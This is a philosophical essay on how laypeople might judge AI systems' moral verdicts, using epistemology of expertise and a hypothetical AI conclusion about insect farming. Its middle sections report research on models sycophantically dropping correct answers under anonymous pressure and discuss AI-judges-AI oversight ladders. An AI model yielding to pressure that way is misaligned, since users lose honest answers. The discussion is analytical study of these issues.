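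The insect conclusion came from a large group of systems, and Clark points out that assessing a group means more than assessing each member. One Large Hadron Collider paper lists 2,926 authors, so nobody could check them all, and a group can work well or badly whatever its members are like. Clark wants outsiders to look at how the group is organised as well. This could be the easiest thing to disclose about AI systems. A developer could publish how many systems took part, who trained them, whether they saw one another's answers, and what happened when one dissented.

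### Whose interests count

Laypeople know to be careful with a scientist's claims about the climate when an oil company funds him. One sceptical website near the top of Anderson's search results named its funder, a think tank that promotes business interests. A developer has much more control over an AI system than a funder has over a scientist. The scientist had views before he took the money and can give it back, whereas the developer pays for the system, decides what it learns from, and trains the values it reasons with.

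How much the developer's interests matter depends on the conclusion. If a company's systems report that AI should make more of society's decisions, or that it would be wrong to slow AI development down, the company gains from people believing them. The layperson should treat such a report much as she would treat a tobacco company's research on smoking. It is harder to see what an AI developer would gain from a ban on mealworm farms. Anderson's test still works if the layperson applies it to the developer instead of the system, and to each conclusion separately.

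The test does miss an important source of bias, the values of the people who train the systems. Suppose the staff who wrote the training material cared a lot about insects. They would have no financial stake, and so no conflict of interest in Anderson's sense. Yet the systems' verdict might only repeat the staff's own opinion, with weeks of machine deliberation making it look like a discovery. It helps that some developers publish documents describing the values they train for, but these describe what the developer intended, and the system may have learned something else.

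Customers like to hear that they are right, so a company that wants to keep them has a reason to let its system give answers that confirm their views. In the insect case this would probably favour a comfortable answer, so an unwelcome conclusion would deserve slightly more trust than a welcome one.

Anderson's other signs of dishonesty are easier to apply to AI. One is citing research that does not support a claim, and a layperson can check for this by looking up a few of a system's references. But what she learns may soon be out of date. A scientist who faked data ten years ago is still the same person, whereas developers replace their models every few months, and a new model may have little in common with the old one except the name.

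### Whether giving way is responding to reasons

The opponent of evolution in Anderson's dialogue never concedes. Language models tend to fail in the opposite way, by agreeing with whoever is talking to them, which researchers call sycophancy. A system that drops its view whenever someone objects would never repeat a refuted claim, so it would look responsible by Anderson's test. But if it would drop the view just as quickly for a bad objection, it is not responding to reasons.

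Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, tried to measure this. They gave nine models 1,000 factual and 2,000 moral questions, each with two possible answers. They then asked again, adding a short note before each question claiming that leading experts, or a large majority of respondents, had chosen one of the answers. The notes gave no reasons. Some supported the answer in the benchmark's key and others supported the other answer. With three strengths of note and three ways of prompting, this came to 972,000 responses. Kim and Flanigan compared how often a misleading note made a model give up a right answer with how often a helpful note made it correct a wrong one. If a model can tell good pressure from bad, its ratio of corrections to surrenders should be greater than 1. The results for the strongest notes were as follows.

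| | Right before any note | Gave up a right answer | Corrected a wrong answer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual, average of nine models | 69.1% | 31.8% | 40.2% | 1.58 |
| Moral, average of nine models | 50.3% | 37.1% | 36.8% | 1.04 |
| Factual, GPT-4o | 84.7% | 6.4% | 20.9% | 3.26 |
| Moral, GPT-4o | 48.6% | 13.1% | 15.3% | 1.17 |

(The average ratios are averages of the nine models' own ratios.)

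Kim and Flanigan conclude that the models cannot tell which direction moral pressure is pushing them in. The first column of the table suggests a simpler explanation. The models scored 50 per cent on questions with two answers, which is what guessing would produce, so their moral answers seem to have had no connection with the key, and the right ones were right by luck. In both of the rates that Kim and Flanigan compare, the note pushes against the model's first answer. A model would therefore abandon right and wrong answers about equally often, and the ratio would be near 1 however the model responded to pressure.

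The coin-toss scores are strange, given that even very small models listed most of the philosophers' points in Zhu and Lazar's study. Perhaps turning the moral questions into a choice between two options made them unclear. Kim and Flanigan use their answer key as something to measure against and do not claim that it is the moral truth.

The models still changed their answers worryingly easily, and this concern does not depend on the answer key. For seven of the nine models, Kim and Flanigan could look separately at answers to which the model had given a probability above 90 per cent. Misleading notes overturned 41.2 per cent of the right moral answers in this group and 19.3 per cent of the right factual ones. Asking the models to reason briefly before answering made them change their answers more often in both directions, and the rate at which GPT-4o gave up right moral answers rose from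 13.1 to 34.1 per cent. Telling the models to ignore outside opinion unless the evidence supported it made them change their answers less often, also in both directions.

Kim and Flanigan also examined 500 cases in which a model had reasoned and then followed a misleading note. In about a third of the factual cases, the written reasoning reached the right answer before the model gave the wrong one, so a careful reader could have spotted the problem. In 81.6 per cent of the moral cases, the note had influenced the reasoning itself. A layperson reading that reasoning would have found that it had the form of a rational response, which is all she can check for under Anderson's test.

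Some of the changed answers in this experiment were defensible, since a report that experts favour an answer is exactly the kind of reason Hardwig thinks laypeople should go by. But these notes named no experts, and a system that people consult for better judgment than their own should not base its verdicts on an anonymous note. The strongest model in the study was GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, so newer systems may be harder to sway.

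A layperson can run a rough version of the experiment herself. She can tell the system, without giving any argument, that small harms never add up, then open a new conversation and tell it that they do. If it agrees both times, she has little reason to trust its original verdict. If it holds firm, she should then give it a real argument, because a developer could train a system to hold firm on anything.

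### Whether a machine can testify

Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that an AI system is not a witness, although the discussion so far has treated it as one with unusual credentials. They start from the common view that nobody can hold a machine morally responsible for what it does. They attribute this to machines lacking the kind of face and body that would let people tell remorse from pretence, but they say their argument works with any other explanation.

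They then add the philosopher Robert Brandom's claim that to assert something is to commit to defending it with reasons and acting accordingly. If nobody can hold a speaker to that commitment, the speaker has not asserted anything. It follows that machines cannot testify, and that their outputs give nobody a reason to believe or do anything unless a person vouches for them and takes responsibility for them.

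Thermometers seem to be a counterexample, because people believe them every day and nobody thinks a thermometer is responsible for anything. Sparrow and Flenady reply that someone, such as the manufacturer or a regulator, has already vouched for the thermometer, and that we are really relying on those people. They borrow Brandom's example of a parrot trained to squawk "That is red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot isn't describing anything, but Brandom allows that a listener can infer that something red is nearby, because the squawks reliably occur when something red is present.

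This concession considerably weakens the argument. Suppose someone finds an old thermometer with no maker's name, tests it in melting ice and boiling water, and gets the right readings. She now has a reason to believe the next reading, though no one else has vouched for the thermometer. Sparrow and Flenady would say she is vouching for it herself. That seems right, but she is entitled to do so only because of the readings she has checked. Brandom also describes a two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire but makes no move to leave, and so does not really mean it, yet a sensible parent would still check for a fire.

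So a machine's output can be evidence even if it is not testimony. The difference still matters for the comparison with science, because Hardwig's argument requires that A has good reasons for *p*. If an AI system is like the parrot, it has no reasons, and a layperson who believes it is in effect reading a dial. Scientists read dials too, as the charm team did with its bubble chamber, but they can explain what the readings mean and answer for them.

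We can also draw fewer conclusions from a reading than from an assertion. If a person tells us that insect farming is wrong, we can ask what that commits her to about pesticides or silk, and object if her answers are inconsistent. Sparrow and Flenady concede that ChatGPT can sometimes trace such connections, but object that it cannot stop when a light turns red, or be held responsible if it fails to. Driverless cars do stop at red lights, so only their objection about responsibility remains.

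Someone might take on that responsibility. Sparrow and Flenady think a person can sometimes vouch for a machine without having to explain how it works. It may be enough that she has seen it prove reliable over time and that her peers trust her judgment, but she usually needs some way to check its outputs against the facts. She could check a count of farmed larvae by visiting the farms. The person best placed to vouch for the claim that small harms add up would probably work for the developer. She would know how the company trained the system, but she might know no better than anyone else whether the claim was true.

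## Looking for a check that does not rely on the source

An employee who vouches for an AI system's moral verdicts needs some way of knowing that they are usually right, and so does anyone deciding whether to believe her. Credentials are not enough to show this. In *Deference to Experts*, Worsnip contrasts two definitions of an expert, one covering anyone with publicly recognised standing in a subject and the other covering only someone with a reliable record of being right. Standing is easy to look up but does not guarantee reliability, which is hard to check. Worsnip thinks Anderson's criteria mostly track standing, so they will not persuade someone who already believes that the institutions conferring it are biased.

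An independent check might persuade her. Such a check tests a source's reliability without relying on judgments of the kind in question.

### Planes, forecasts and reactors

Science has many independent checks. Anyone can find out whether it rained when a forecaster said it would, or whether a car starts after a mechanic has worked on it. In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, Nguyen calls a subject obvious if it produces results whose success an average adult can recognise. The results can come from a whole field. Nguyen can barely understand what an aeronautical engineer says about planes, but he trusts the field because planes rarely crash. That gives him a reason to trust its licences and peer review, and so to trust an engineer who has passed them. In medicine, people who can't follow a drug trial can still see that far fewer children die of infections than a century ago.

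Worsnip objects that checking an expert's track record requires an independent way of knowing the truth, and that someone who has one hardly needs the expert. This is too pessimistic about forecasts, since a person who sees rain on Tuesday can check Monday's forecast without knowing how to predict the weather.

Other subjects offer laypeople no such results. Nguyen calls these subjects subtle, and his examples include particle physics, number theory and abstract expressionist painting. For some of them, laypeople can use what Philip Kitcher calls indirect calibration, which means trusting a field they can't test because a field they can test relies on it successfully. Laypeople know that nuclear reactors and bombs work, so they have a reason to trust nuclear engineers. The engineers rely on particle physicists, so laypeople have a reason to trust particle physics too, and then to trust the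 field's rankings of its own experts.

A working reactor is weaker evidence for the charm result than it seems. It depends on how neutrons behave in uranium, and it would run just as well if the charm team had miscounted its 37 events. The reactor supports physicists' methods, training and habits of mutual criticism, and the layperson has to assume that these work about as well for charmed particles as for neutrons. That assumption is fairly safe, because physicists with similar training use similar statistics on both. Someone who trusted an AI system's ethics because its engineering worked would be making a much larger assumption of the same kind.

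A test that anyone can understand can also come too late, as the mortgage crash did. Elijah Millgram, whom Nguyen discusses, thinks the crash happened because outsiders found high finance so hard to check. He also thinks outsiders can hardly judge any academic subject, and points out that a dean who is hiring has to take a department's word about the candidates.

### Why morality may have no test

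Michael Cholbi argued in 2007 that people who need moral experts can never identify them. In Nguyen's account of the argument, Cholbi grants that moral experts may exist and could recognise one another. But a moral expert produces good advice, and recognising good advice takes some moral discernment. Looking at the expert's reasons does not help, because telling good moral reasons from bad ones takes the same discernment. Anyone with enough discernment to do this does not need the advice. Cholbi calls this the credentials problem.

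As it stands, the argument does not account for indirect calibration, so Nguyen adds the premise that no testable field relies on morality. He calls a subject a cognitive island if it has no test that outsiders can use and no link to a subject that has one. Only experts can recognise other experts in such a subject. He thinks morality and aesthetics are likely examples but does not try to prove it.

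The insect conclusion makes it plausible that moral claims cannot be checked independently of their source. If AI systems gave engineers the wrong neutron data, a reactor would not run as expected, but no machine stops working if the systems are wrong that small harms add up. Courts and hospital committees do rely on moral claims, but whether a court has done its job well is partly a moral question.

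Sarah McGrath wants a check that people on all sides could accept. In *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*, Sherman (2014) quotes her as saying that we have no independent check "not itself subject to significant controversy" on who is getting moral questions right. In a passage that Nguyen quotes, she says there is nothing like an eye exam for moral vision. She uses the example of cobblers in *Sarah McGrath*, an episode of Pierson and Gibert's bioethics podcast. Two cobblers may have different theories of shoemaking, but their customers can tell whose shoes are comfortable and last. Singer and Korsgaard have different theories of ethics, but we have to use our own moral judgment to say which of them gets better answers.

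McGrath still thinks that this difference between morality and other subjects is one of degree. Many people believe that a society with immoral policies will fare worse because of them, and she mentions unrest as evidence of injustice. Such feedback is hard to collect even in a hospital. *Moral Expertise in Clinical Ethics* argues that clinical ethicists can be experts, but identifies the lack of good feedback on their proficiency as a central obstacle.

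Feedback works best when those who suffer from a mistake can complain, as patients and citizens can but larvae can't. A country that banned insect farming on the advice of AI systems would soon learn what the ban cost its farmers, but it couldn't tell from that whether the ban was right.

### What people with some moral judgment can check

Nguyen thinks Cholbi goes too far. Cholbi treats people as either experts or complete novices, but most people can judge some moral questions well and need help with others. Even experts consult one another. Nguyen describes several cases in which someone with reasonable judgment finds an adviser worth trusting, and three of these cases fit AI systems fairly well.

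In the first, a teacher must decide immediately whether to report a student who plagiarised but says he did not fully understand the citation rules. The teacher and his friend Samantha nearly always agree once both have thought a case through, but she reaches her conclusion in moments, while he needs a month. So he takes her advice and gives the student another chance. An AI system could earn trust in the same way. A user could record her own considered verdicts for a year and check how often the system had reached the same ones in seconds. But she can test it only on questions that she eventually answers for herself, and the insect question may not be one of them.

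Nguyen's next case comes closer to what she needs. A man knows that he misjudges matters of race. His friend Jed has good judgment on the moral questions that both of them can assess, so when Jed calls his Halloween costume insensitive, the man believes him without seeing why and changes it. He is assuming that moral skill carries over from one part of morality to another. That assumption is reasonable for people, because we have known many of them and have some idea of which virtues go together, but we have much less experience with AI systems. Tiny harms to trillions of larvae are also very different from anything that a layperson and a system could both have assessed.

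There seems to be a limit to how far someone can trust an adviser she chose for agreeing with her. She learns little if he agrees again, and if he disagrees, this looks like evidence that he is less reliable than she thought. She could then recognise an adviser as her equal, but never as her superior. Nguyen answers with the case of Scott, an academic adviser who keeps challenging a student's settled views with new arguments. The student usually ends up thinking that Scott's arguments are better than his own, which gives him a reason to think that Scott is the greater expert. McGrath similarly suggests that someone who has often come round to another person's view after disagreeing may reasonably expect that person to be right about their present disagreements.

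A layperson could use this test on an AI system now. She could record each moral disagreement in which the system changed her mind, wait some months, and count how many of the changes she still endorsed after talking to people who disagreed. She would have to check that she was moved by the arguments and not by the system's skill at persuasion. If she still endorsed nearly all of the changes, she would have some reason to trust the system on a question where she could not follow its reasoning. That reason would be stronger if the question was similar to those on her list.

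### Flawed judges and public credentials

None of these methods helps someone whose moral judgment is badly wrong to begin with. A member of the Ku Klux Klan will find other racists wise, take their advice and become more confident in his views. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber. It can happen even to a diligent, honest person if she relies on experts to correct her views, uses those same views to choose the experts, and has no check independent of those views.

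Nguyen suspects that people get carried away faster when technology gives them more advisers to choose from, and AI systems could provide many. Someone might try several and keep the one whose moral reasoning impressed her most, which could be the worst of them if her own judgment is poor. Listening to everyone equally would not solve the problem. Nguyen cites computer simulations by Bert Baumgaertner in which this worked only if the more confident agents were also more likely to be right. Without that assumption, the most entrenched beliefs spread.

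A person with good judgment may find a good adviser, but she cannot prove this to people who judge differently. Nguyen's example is a dispute over health care between arch-conservatives and ultra-liberals, who would choose different experts for the same reasons they hold different positions. He concludes that a universally accepted credential for moral expertise is impossible as long as morality is a cognitive island and people disagree about it substantially. Like-minded groups can still have their own credentials. A panel of philosophers could certify an AI system and reassure people who trust philosophers, but a mealworm farmer could reasonably ask why their approval should count.

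The history of slavery provides one partial, public check. McGrath argued that on hotly disputed moral questions, we have no more reason to suspect error in our opponents than in ourselves. Nathan King replied that abolitionists did have such a reason, because many of their opponents had money in the slave trade. McGrath accepted this. As Sherman points out, we cannot independently check that money distorts moral views, but we know that it distorts views on other subjects. This is a sort of indirect calibration, since it applies to moral views what people have learned about error on subjects where they can test for it.

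People could examine an AI system in the same way, for instance by checking whether its verdicts change with the order of the options or with irrelevant emotional details. Both sides of a moral dispute could accept the results. But this check can only give reasons to distrust a source, because a system without any known bias could still start from a false moral premise. McGrath also doubts that any current controversy has a side that clearly depends on bias, bad arguments or false information. Sherman offers same-sex marriage and the equality of women as possible examples, but he calls his case tentative.

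### Proofs that few people can follow

AI systems now produce mathematics that few people can follow, but outsiders can check some of it. On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model (OpenAI, 2026, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). Many came with proofs in Lean, a language for writing proofs in enough detail that a small program can confirm every step. OpenAI warned that results without such proofs could contain errors (The Next Web, 2026, *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*). As of 7 October, mathematicians had had only a day to look for such errors.

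Nguyen says he cannot tell a good proof in number theory from mechanically generated garbage. If the proof were written in Lean, he would not have to, because he could run the checker himself or rely on the many people who can. It would not matter whether the author was honest, competent or human. Someone who knows the subject would still have to confirm that the formal statement means what the paper claims, since a model could prove an easier theorem and describe it as a harder one. But reading a statement takes much less work than following the proof. If a manuscript has no formal proof, a layperson has to wait for mathematicians to read it.

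Even a subtle subject can gain a check that doesn't rely on its experts' judgment. Number theorists once had only one another to check their proofs, and now they can use a proof checker. It is natural to hope that someone will build an equivalent for ethics.

A proof checker could test only whether the insect conclusion follows from its premises. It could not test the premises themselves, such as the claim that small harms add up. Mathematics also has unproved premises, but most mathematicians accept the same axioms, and those who don't can still agree on what follows from them. In ethics, the disputed claims are often the axioms. A formal proof of the insect conclusion would still leave the layperson to accept or reject the premises, though she would know she had the complete list.

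Any substitute for the checker therefore has to say something about premises. Writers have suggested several, and all of them would provide some evidence.

### Choosing methods by their results elsewhere

Carl Shulman, a researcher on advanced AI, has a plan that Bentham's Bulldog describes as arguably the most promising. Developers would train a number of superintelligent systems, each with a different "epistemic constitution", meaning a general approach to forming beliefs. The systems might differ in how much weight they give to intuitions, whether they trust intuitions about particular cases or about general principles, and how they balance simplicity against fitting every piece of data. Developers would then test them on questions whose answers people can verify, in areas such as mathematics, physical science and forecasting. The systems with the best results would then answer the questions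 whose answers nobody can verify.

If the plan worked, it would show publicly which ways of reasoning succeed in areas where results can be observed. Conservatives and liberals could both look at the forecasting scores. Of all the proposals, this one therefore comes closest to an independent check like an eye exam.

Bentham's Bulldog raises the main worries himself. Good reasoning about verifiable questions might mostly involve finding simple theories that fit the data, whereas ethics might depend on starting with the right intuitions. In the insect case, imagine two systems that have the same excellent record in physics and forecasting but disagree about whether small harms to separate animals add up. No result in physics or forecasting depends on which system is right, so their records can't settle the disagreement. Indirect calibration worked for particle physics because engineers used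 physicists' results, and reactors would have failed if the relevant results had been badly wrong. Shulman's plan, by contrast, tests the reasoner on other subjects without using any of its moral results.

A defender can answer that how a system reasons may affect which moral premises it accepts. Bentham's Bulldog points out that people often neglect the scale of a problem because they cannot picture large numbers, and he expects superintelligent systems to lack such biases. People who feel the same about a million larvae as about a trillion may be making this mistake, and a system that handles quantities well elsewhere might avoid it. But a system's skill with quantities would not show that someone who understands the numbers is wrong to deny that tiny harms add up.

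Bentham's Bulldog reports no trial of the plan, which in full requires systems that do not yet exist, but researchers could test a small version with present models. They could give one model twenty different sets of instructions on how to reason, score its forecasts under each set on events whose outcomes became known after its training, and then ask it the same moral questions under each set. If the best forecasters disagreed about ethics as much as the worst, forecasting success would not be narrowing the range of moral answers, and the plan would look much less promising. If the best forecasters disagreed less, that would modestly support the plan.

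### Letting each generation judge the next

Another plan that Bentham's Bulldog describes relies on people's ability to recognise better philosophy than they can produce. Many philosophers can tell that Derek Parfit's work is very good, but few could have written it. Human philosophers would design tests of philosophical skill, and developers would use the tests to improve AI systems until the systems were somewhat better than the philosophers. Each generation of systems would then assess the next. He compares this to scalable oversight, a family of methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors.

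The judges would grade the quality of the reasoning, not whether they agreed with the answers. A layperson would then know that each generation had met a standard set by the one before, going back to human philosophers, but not whether the standard had stayed the same. Suppose each step has a 5 per cent chance of introducing an error that the new judges cannot see because they share it. The chance of completing twenty steps without such an error is 0.95 to the twentieth power, or about 36 per cent. The 5 per cent is invented, but even a fairly small risk becomes serious if there are many steps and no outside check can catch mistakes.

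The ladder also fits Nguyen's description of a runaway echo chamber, because each generation uses its own abilities to choose its successors, with no independent check on those abilities. Good judges may choose successors who judge even better, but if the first philosophers share a blind spot about tiny harms, later systems may defend it with increasing skill. Grading skill instead of agreement helps somewhat. But Bentham's Bulldog allows that a sufficiently wrong answer is evidence of bad reasoning, so a judge's own opinions will still affect the grades.

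He also worries that an ideal Kantian may be no worse a philosopher than an ideal utilitarian, in which case greater skill would not lead everyone to the same view. His other worry is that a system's ability to recognise good philosophy might at some point no longer exceed its ability to do it, and then its step-by-step improvement would stop. He thinks this would be a little surprising, since in other fields the ability to recognise good work seems to stay ahead of the ability to produce it.

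Bentham's Bulldog reports no trial of the ladder either. The closest thing to a trial so far may be the version of MoReBench that AI models rewrote and reviewed, on which a tiny model scored nearly as well as one of the strongest. It wasn't intended as a ladder, but it is a warning that AI judges can approve a standard that no longer separates good work from mediocre work.

Researchers could test the ladder more directly in mathematics. Each generation of models would grade the next on informal proofs without a proof checker, and the researchers would then use Lean to count the false proofs each generation had accepted. If the count rose at each step, there would be little reason to trust a ladder in ethics, where nobody could count the errors. If it fell, the ladder would have passed a real test, although judges in mathematics start out agreeing about the axioms and judges in ethics may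 not.

### Agreement with settled cases

A simpler check is whether a system gives the right answer when nearly everyone agrees what it is. If it approved of slavery, or of torturing an animal for fun, people would have a good reason to ignore its views on insects. This check uses moral judgments to test moral judgments, so it isn't independent. But almost all of us share the judgments it relies on, which gets around part of Nguyen's public problem. For example, a conservative and a liberal who disagree about health care can agree that a system is wrong to approve of slavery.

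A layperson learns much less when a system passes the test than when it fails. Models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, which repeatedly condemns slavery, so a system can give the accepted answers without being able to work them out. Suppose a layperson thinks a system is equally likely to have good moral judgment or merely to repeat accepted views. If either kind of system would get all hundred test questions right, the odds are still even after a perfect score.

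Testers can make the test harder by inventing cases that no one has written about. They could show these cases to people from many backgrounds, keep the ones on which nearly all of them agree, and see whether the system agrees too. Success would show that the system can extend ordinary moral judgment to new situations, which is worth knowing before asking it about a broken promise or an unfair will. It would be little evidence that the system is right about insect farming, where its answer would be valuable because people have no shared view.

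A system could also fail the test because it is right. David Killoren, whose argument Sherman discusses, suggests that most people throughout history who were as well placed as we are to judge such questions probably found slavery permissible. Sherman has doubts about this, but slavery had educated defenders for many centuries. If they had tested an AI system against the cases they considered settled, they might have rejected it for condemning slavery. MacAskill wanted a long reflection because of mistakes of this kind.

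Researchers have already tried versions of this test. Kim and Flanigan's models did no better than guessing on their moral questions, yet Bentham's Bulldog observes that current models agree that pointless intense pain is bad. Results evidently depend heavily on how the testers choose and word the cases, so a layperson should look at some of the questions before giving the score any weight.

### Testing on past moral change

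A test on historical cases might show whether a source can avoid the errors of its time. Jeremy Bentham argued for taking animals' suffering seriously, and John Stuart Mill for women's equality, long before most people agreed. Both were utilitarians, who hold that the right action is the one with the best consequences for everyone's welfare. Pierson suggests in the interview that utilitarians were also early supporters of prison reform, the abolition of slavery and gay rights. McGrath agrees that such a record would count in favour of utilitarianism, and adds that one would have to compare it with the records of Kantians and others.

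She also describes how someone could abuse such a record. A utilitarian might say that surgeons should kill one healthy patient and use his organs to save five others, and that people who object are behind the times again. Pierson doubts that any utilitarian would say this and thinks they are more likely to use the record to argue for giving weight to future people. McGrath concedes that the record would lend that view some support.

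The same pattern would support the conclusion about insects, since it extends concern to another neglected group. But the familiar examples of progress are few and similar, so very different rules would fit them equally well. A system that always recommended caring about whoever is left out would have been right about slaves, women and gay people. It would also recommend caring about insects, and perhaps plants, whether or not it understood anything about suffering. Moral concern has also narrowed in some cases. Many people now feel they owe their dead ancestors less than earlier generations felt they did, and few of them regard this as a moral failure.

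Researchers could test an AI system by training it only on text from before a certain date, letting it reflect, and seeing whether it reaches moral views that became widely accepted later. It would be impressive if a model that had read nothing written after 1700 worked out that slavery was wrong, because it could not simply be copying the majority. It might, however, have picked up the argument from early critics of slavery.

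The result would depend partly on who wrote the old texts. Sherman suggests that people who accepted slavery may often have been a minority, because the surviving views are mostly those of the powerful, who were also the most likely to profit from it. A model trained on surviving books would learn from a lot of writing by slave owners and very little by slaves. If it failed the test, the cause might be its training data rather than its reasoning.

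A deeper problem with the scoring is that researchers would count a change as progress if people today approve of it, so a high score would show that the model could predict what we think. If moral truth is what people would accept after good reflection, this is some evidence of moral insight, but only if reflection caused the change, and often it didn't. McGrath thinks American opinion about same-sex couples changed quickly in the 1990s largely because beloved public figures came out as gay. A model that understood celebrity well could have predicted this change even if a wiser model missed it.

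Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *ProgressGym*, came close to this kind of test. They took existing language models, trained them further on texts from each century since the thirteenth, and set tasks that include predicting how values will change. But the original models had already been trained on modern text, which in effect gave them the answers. A clean test would need a model trained only on text from before its cut-off date. Far less text survives from earlier centuries, so such a model would probably be much weaker than the systems whose moral conclusions people may one day have to judge.

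Researchers running a clean test should also count false alarms, where the model endorses something we now reject. Around 1910, many educated reformers believed that eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who has children, was a moral advance that the public would come to appreciate. A model trained on writing from that period might correctly predict votes for women and also recommend sterilising the poor. If researchers checked only for the changes we now welcome, they would give the model a perfect score.

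## Judging whether agreement is evidence

The reformers who supported eugenics around 1910 could point out how many other educated people agreed with them. The conclusion about insects also has many supporters, a large group of AI systems that reached it together. Laypeople give a lot of weight to how many scientists agree, and Anderson's search for climate experts was largely an attempt to find out how many of them did. How much weight agreement deserves depends on how people came to agree, and in a healthy science, researchers start out doing different things.

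### Spreading researchers over different methods

In 1990, Philip Kitcher published a mathematical model of the division of cognitive labour. Suppose ten chemists want to find the structure of an important molecule. They can work it out from X-ray images or build physical models until one fits. Exactly one of these methods can succeed, and there is a 60 per cent chance that it is the X-ray method. Each extra person on the right method halves the chance that the group misses the answer. With *n* people working on it, the X-ray method therefore has a 0.6(1 − 0.5^*n*) chance of success, and model-building has a 0.4(1 − 0.5^*n*) chance. The group's chance is the sum of the two, because both methods can't succeed.

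| Chemists on X-rays | Chemists building models | Chance that someone finds the structure |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.966 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.969 |

The tenth chemist on X-rays raises the chance of success by less than a thousandth, while the first to try model-building raises it by 20 percentage points. Yet a chemist who asks only which method is more likely to work will choose X-rays. If all ten reason this way, each makes a sensible choice, but their combined chance of success is more than a third lower than it could have been.

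Kitcher argued that ambition can help divide scientists between methods. Suppose one member of the successful team, chosen at random, gets all the credit. With everyone on X-rays, each chemist has a 6 per cent chance of getting the credit, but someone who switches to model-building has a 20 per cent chance. If the chemists care about credit, they will keep switching until six are on X-rays and four are building models, which is almost as good as the best split. Copies of a single AI system would share one estimate of which method is better, and would have no reason to divide between the methods unless someone gave them one.

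The chemists can also see when a method has worked, since a proposed structure either fits the X-ray images or doesn't. Ethics also has rival methods. To find out whether small harms add up, one system might start from firm judgments about particular cases and another from general principles. But there is no image against which everyone can check the answers. Outsiders can only see who agrees, and perhaps whether those who agree used different methods.

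### Disciples, copyists and chicken-sexers

Goldman asks how much evidence agreement provides when it comes from a guru's disciples, who believe whatever he believes. He answers with Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a belief on new evidence. The size of the update depends on how much more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose an expert, X, accepts 80 per cent of the true claims put to her and 20 per cent of the false ones. Her acceptance is four times as likely if a claim is true, so a layperson who began at even odds should become 80 per cent confident. If a second expert, Y, is just as good and makes up his mind separately, his agreement multiplies the odds by four again, to 16 to 1, or about 94 per cent. If Y is X's disciple, he would have agreed with her whether or not the claim was true, so his agreement, like that of every other disciple, leaves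 the odds at 4 to 1.

Y's agreement can be worthless as evidence even if he often ignores X. Suppose he adopts only 40 per cent of her opinions, but is no more likely to adopt the true ones than the false ones. Goldman calls him a non-discriminating reflector. His agreement adds something only if he would sometimes have noticed that X was wrong, either by looking at the matter himself or by testing her reasons against objections she had not considered. Goldman thinks laypeople can often assume this about scientists, who criticise one another's work.

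Coady (2007) argues in *When experts disagree* that dependent opinions sometimes add evidence. The survey *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, by Alves and Posselt, explains his example of people who repeat whatever a certain meteorologist predicts. They may know little about weather and still be good judges of meteorologists. If sensible people who know her record all rely on her, a newcomer has more reason to believe her forecast than if he had heard it from her alone. That seems right, but he learns from their agreement only that she is reliable, so he gains nothing more when the same people repeat her next forecast. Copies of an AI do not provide even this evidence of reliability, because they never examined the original's record and decided to follow it.

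In 2013, Jennifer Lackey argued that we don't need a principle about dependence at all. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* explains her argument with a student, Chad, who copies Beth's answer in a logic exam. If Chad checked the answer first, or at least considered whether Beth was any good at logic, his agreement gives an onlooker some evidence. If he copied blindly, he was irrational, and we can disregard his opinion for that reason alone.

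Barnett replies with a case in which everyone is rational. Dawn can tell the sex of a chicken from how it moves its head, and millions of other people can tell from how it struts. Each method is right 90 per cent of the time, and nobody misapplies either. Dawn judges a passing chicken female, and the millions judge it male. An onlooker should be undecided, because one of two equally good methods has failed and she can't tell which. The millions count as one opinion, even if they have never met or copied anyone, because they all use the same method.

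Barnett concludes that the onlooker should ask how predictable the agreement was before she heard it. If she could have been certain that the second person would agree with the first, his agreement gives her no new evidence. By this test, identical copies of an AI system that answer the same question in the same way count as one source, even if the copies never communicate.

Copies of a language model can give different answers, because the model usually picks its words partly at random. Barnett describes a similar case. Chad rolls a die, writes the opposite of Beth's answer if he gets a six, and otherwise copies her. Nobody can predict his answer for certain, and he is right more often than not, yet someone who has seen Beth's answer learns nothing more from his. Someone who hasn't seen Beth's answer could work it out from what a thousand such Chads wrote. Similarly, asking one system a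 question a thousand times shows what it tends to answer, but not whether that answer is correct.

### When knowledge is the best explanation

Strictly requiring separate opinions would discredit a lot of good science. The charm paper had 99 authors, who relied on one another at every stage. Miller objects to Goldman's view on these grounds in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, pointing out that large groups that divide up the work do better than isolated individuals, and that discussion usually improves a committee's conclusion. He proposes that outsiders ask what best explains a consensus. The members may know something, but they may also have been lucky, share a bias they are unlikely ever to notice, or want to present a united front. In 1956, leading American geneticists issued a joint report on atomic radiation that hid serious disagreements about safe doses, because they worried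 that physicists would otherwise claim the subject and doubted that the public could cope with uncertainty.

According to Miller, knowledge is the best explanation when a consensus meets three conditions, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

1. **Social calibration.** The members share standards of evidence and mean the same thing by what they agree on. A 1994 United Nations conference on population fell short of this if, as one scholar argues, it reached agreement by leaving terms such as "family planning" open to interpretation.
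2. **Apparent consilience of evidence.** Different kinds of evidence seem to support the conclusion, and nobody is ignoring or suppressing evidence against it.
3. **Social diversity.** The people who agree have different backgrounds, interests and sources of money.

Miller needs the condition about evidence because a varied group can still agree on a mistake. For about 30 years from the mid-1950s, medical researchers agreed that excess acid caused stomach ulcers. An eminent scientist seemed to have refuted the theory that bacteria caused them, physiologists doubted that bacteria could live in the stomach, and drug companies earned more from antacids than they would have from a single course of antibiotics. These pressures were largely unrelated, but they all favoured wrongly rejecting the bacterial theory.

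Evidence alone is not enough either. Miller imagines a consensus that passive smoking is harmless, supported by population studies and chemical analysis of smoke. Anyone who then learned that tobacco companies had funded all this research would stop trusting the consensus, even without finding a fault in any of the studies.

### Eugenics

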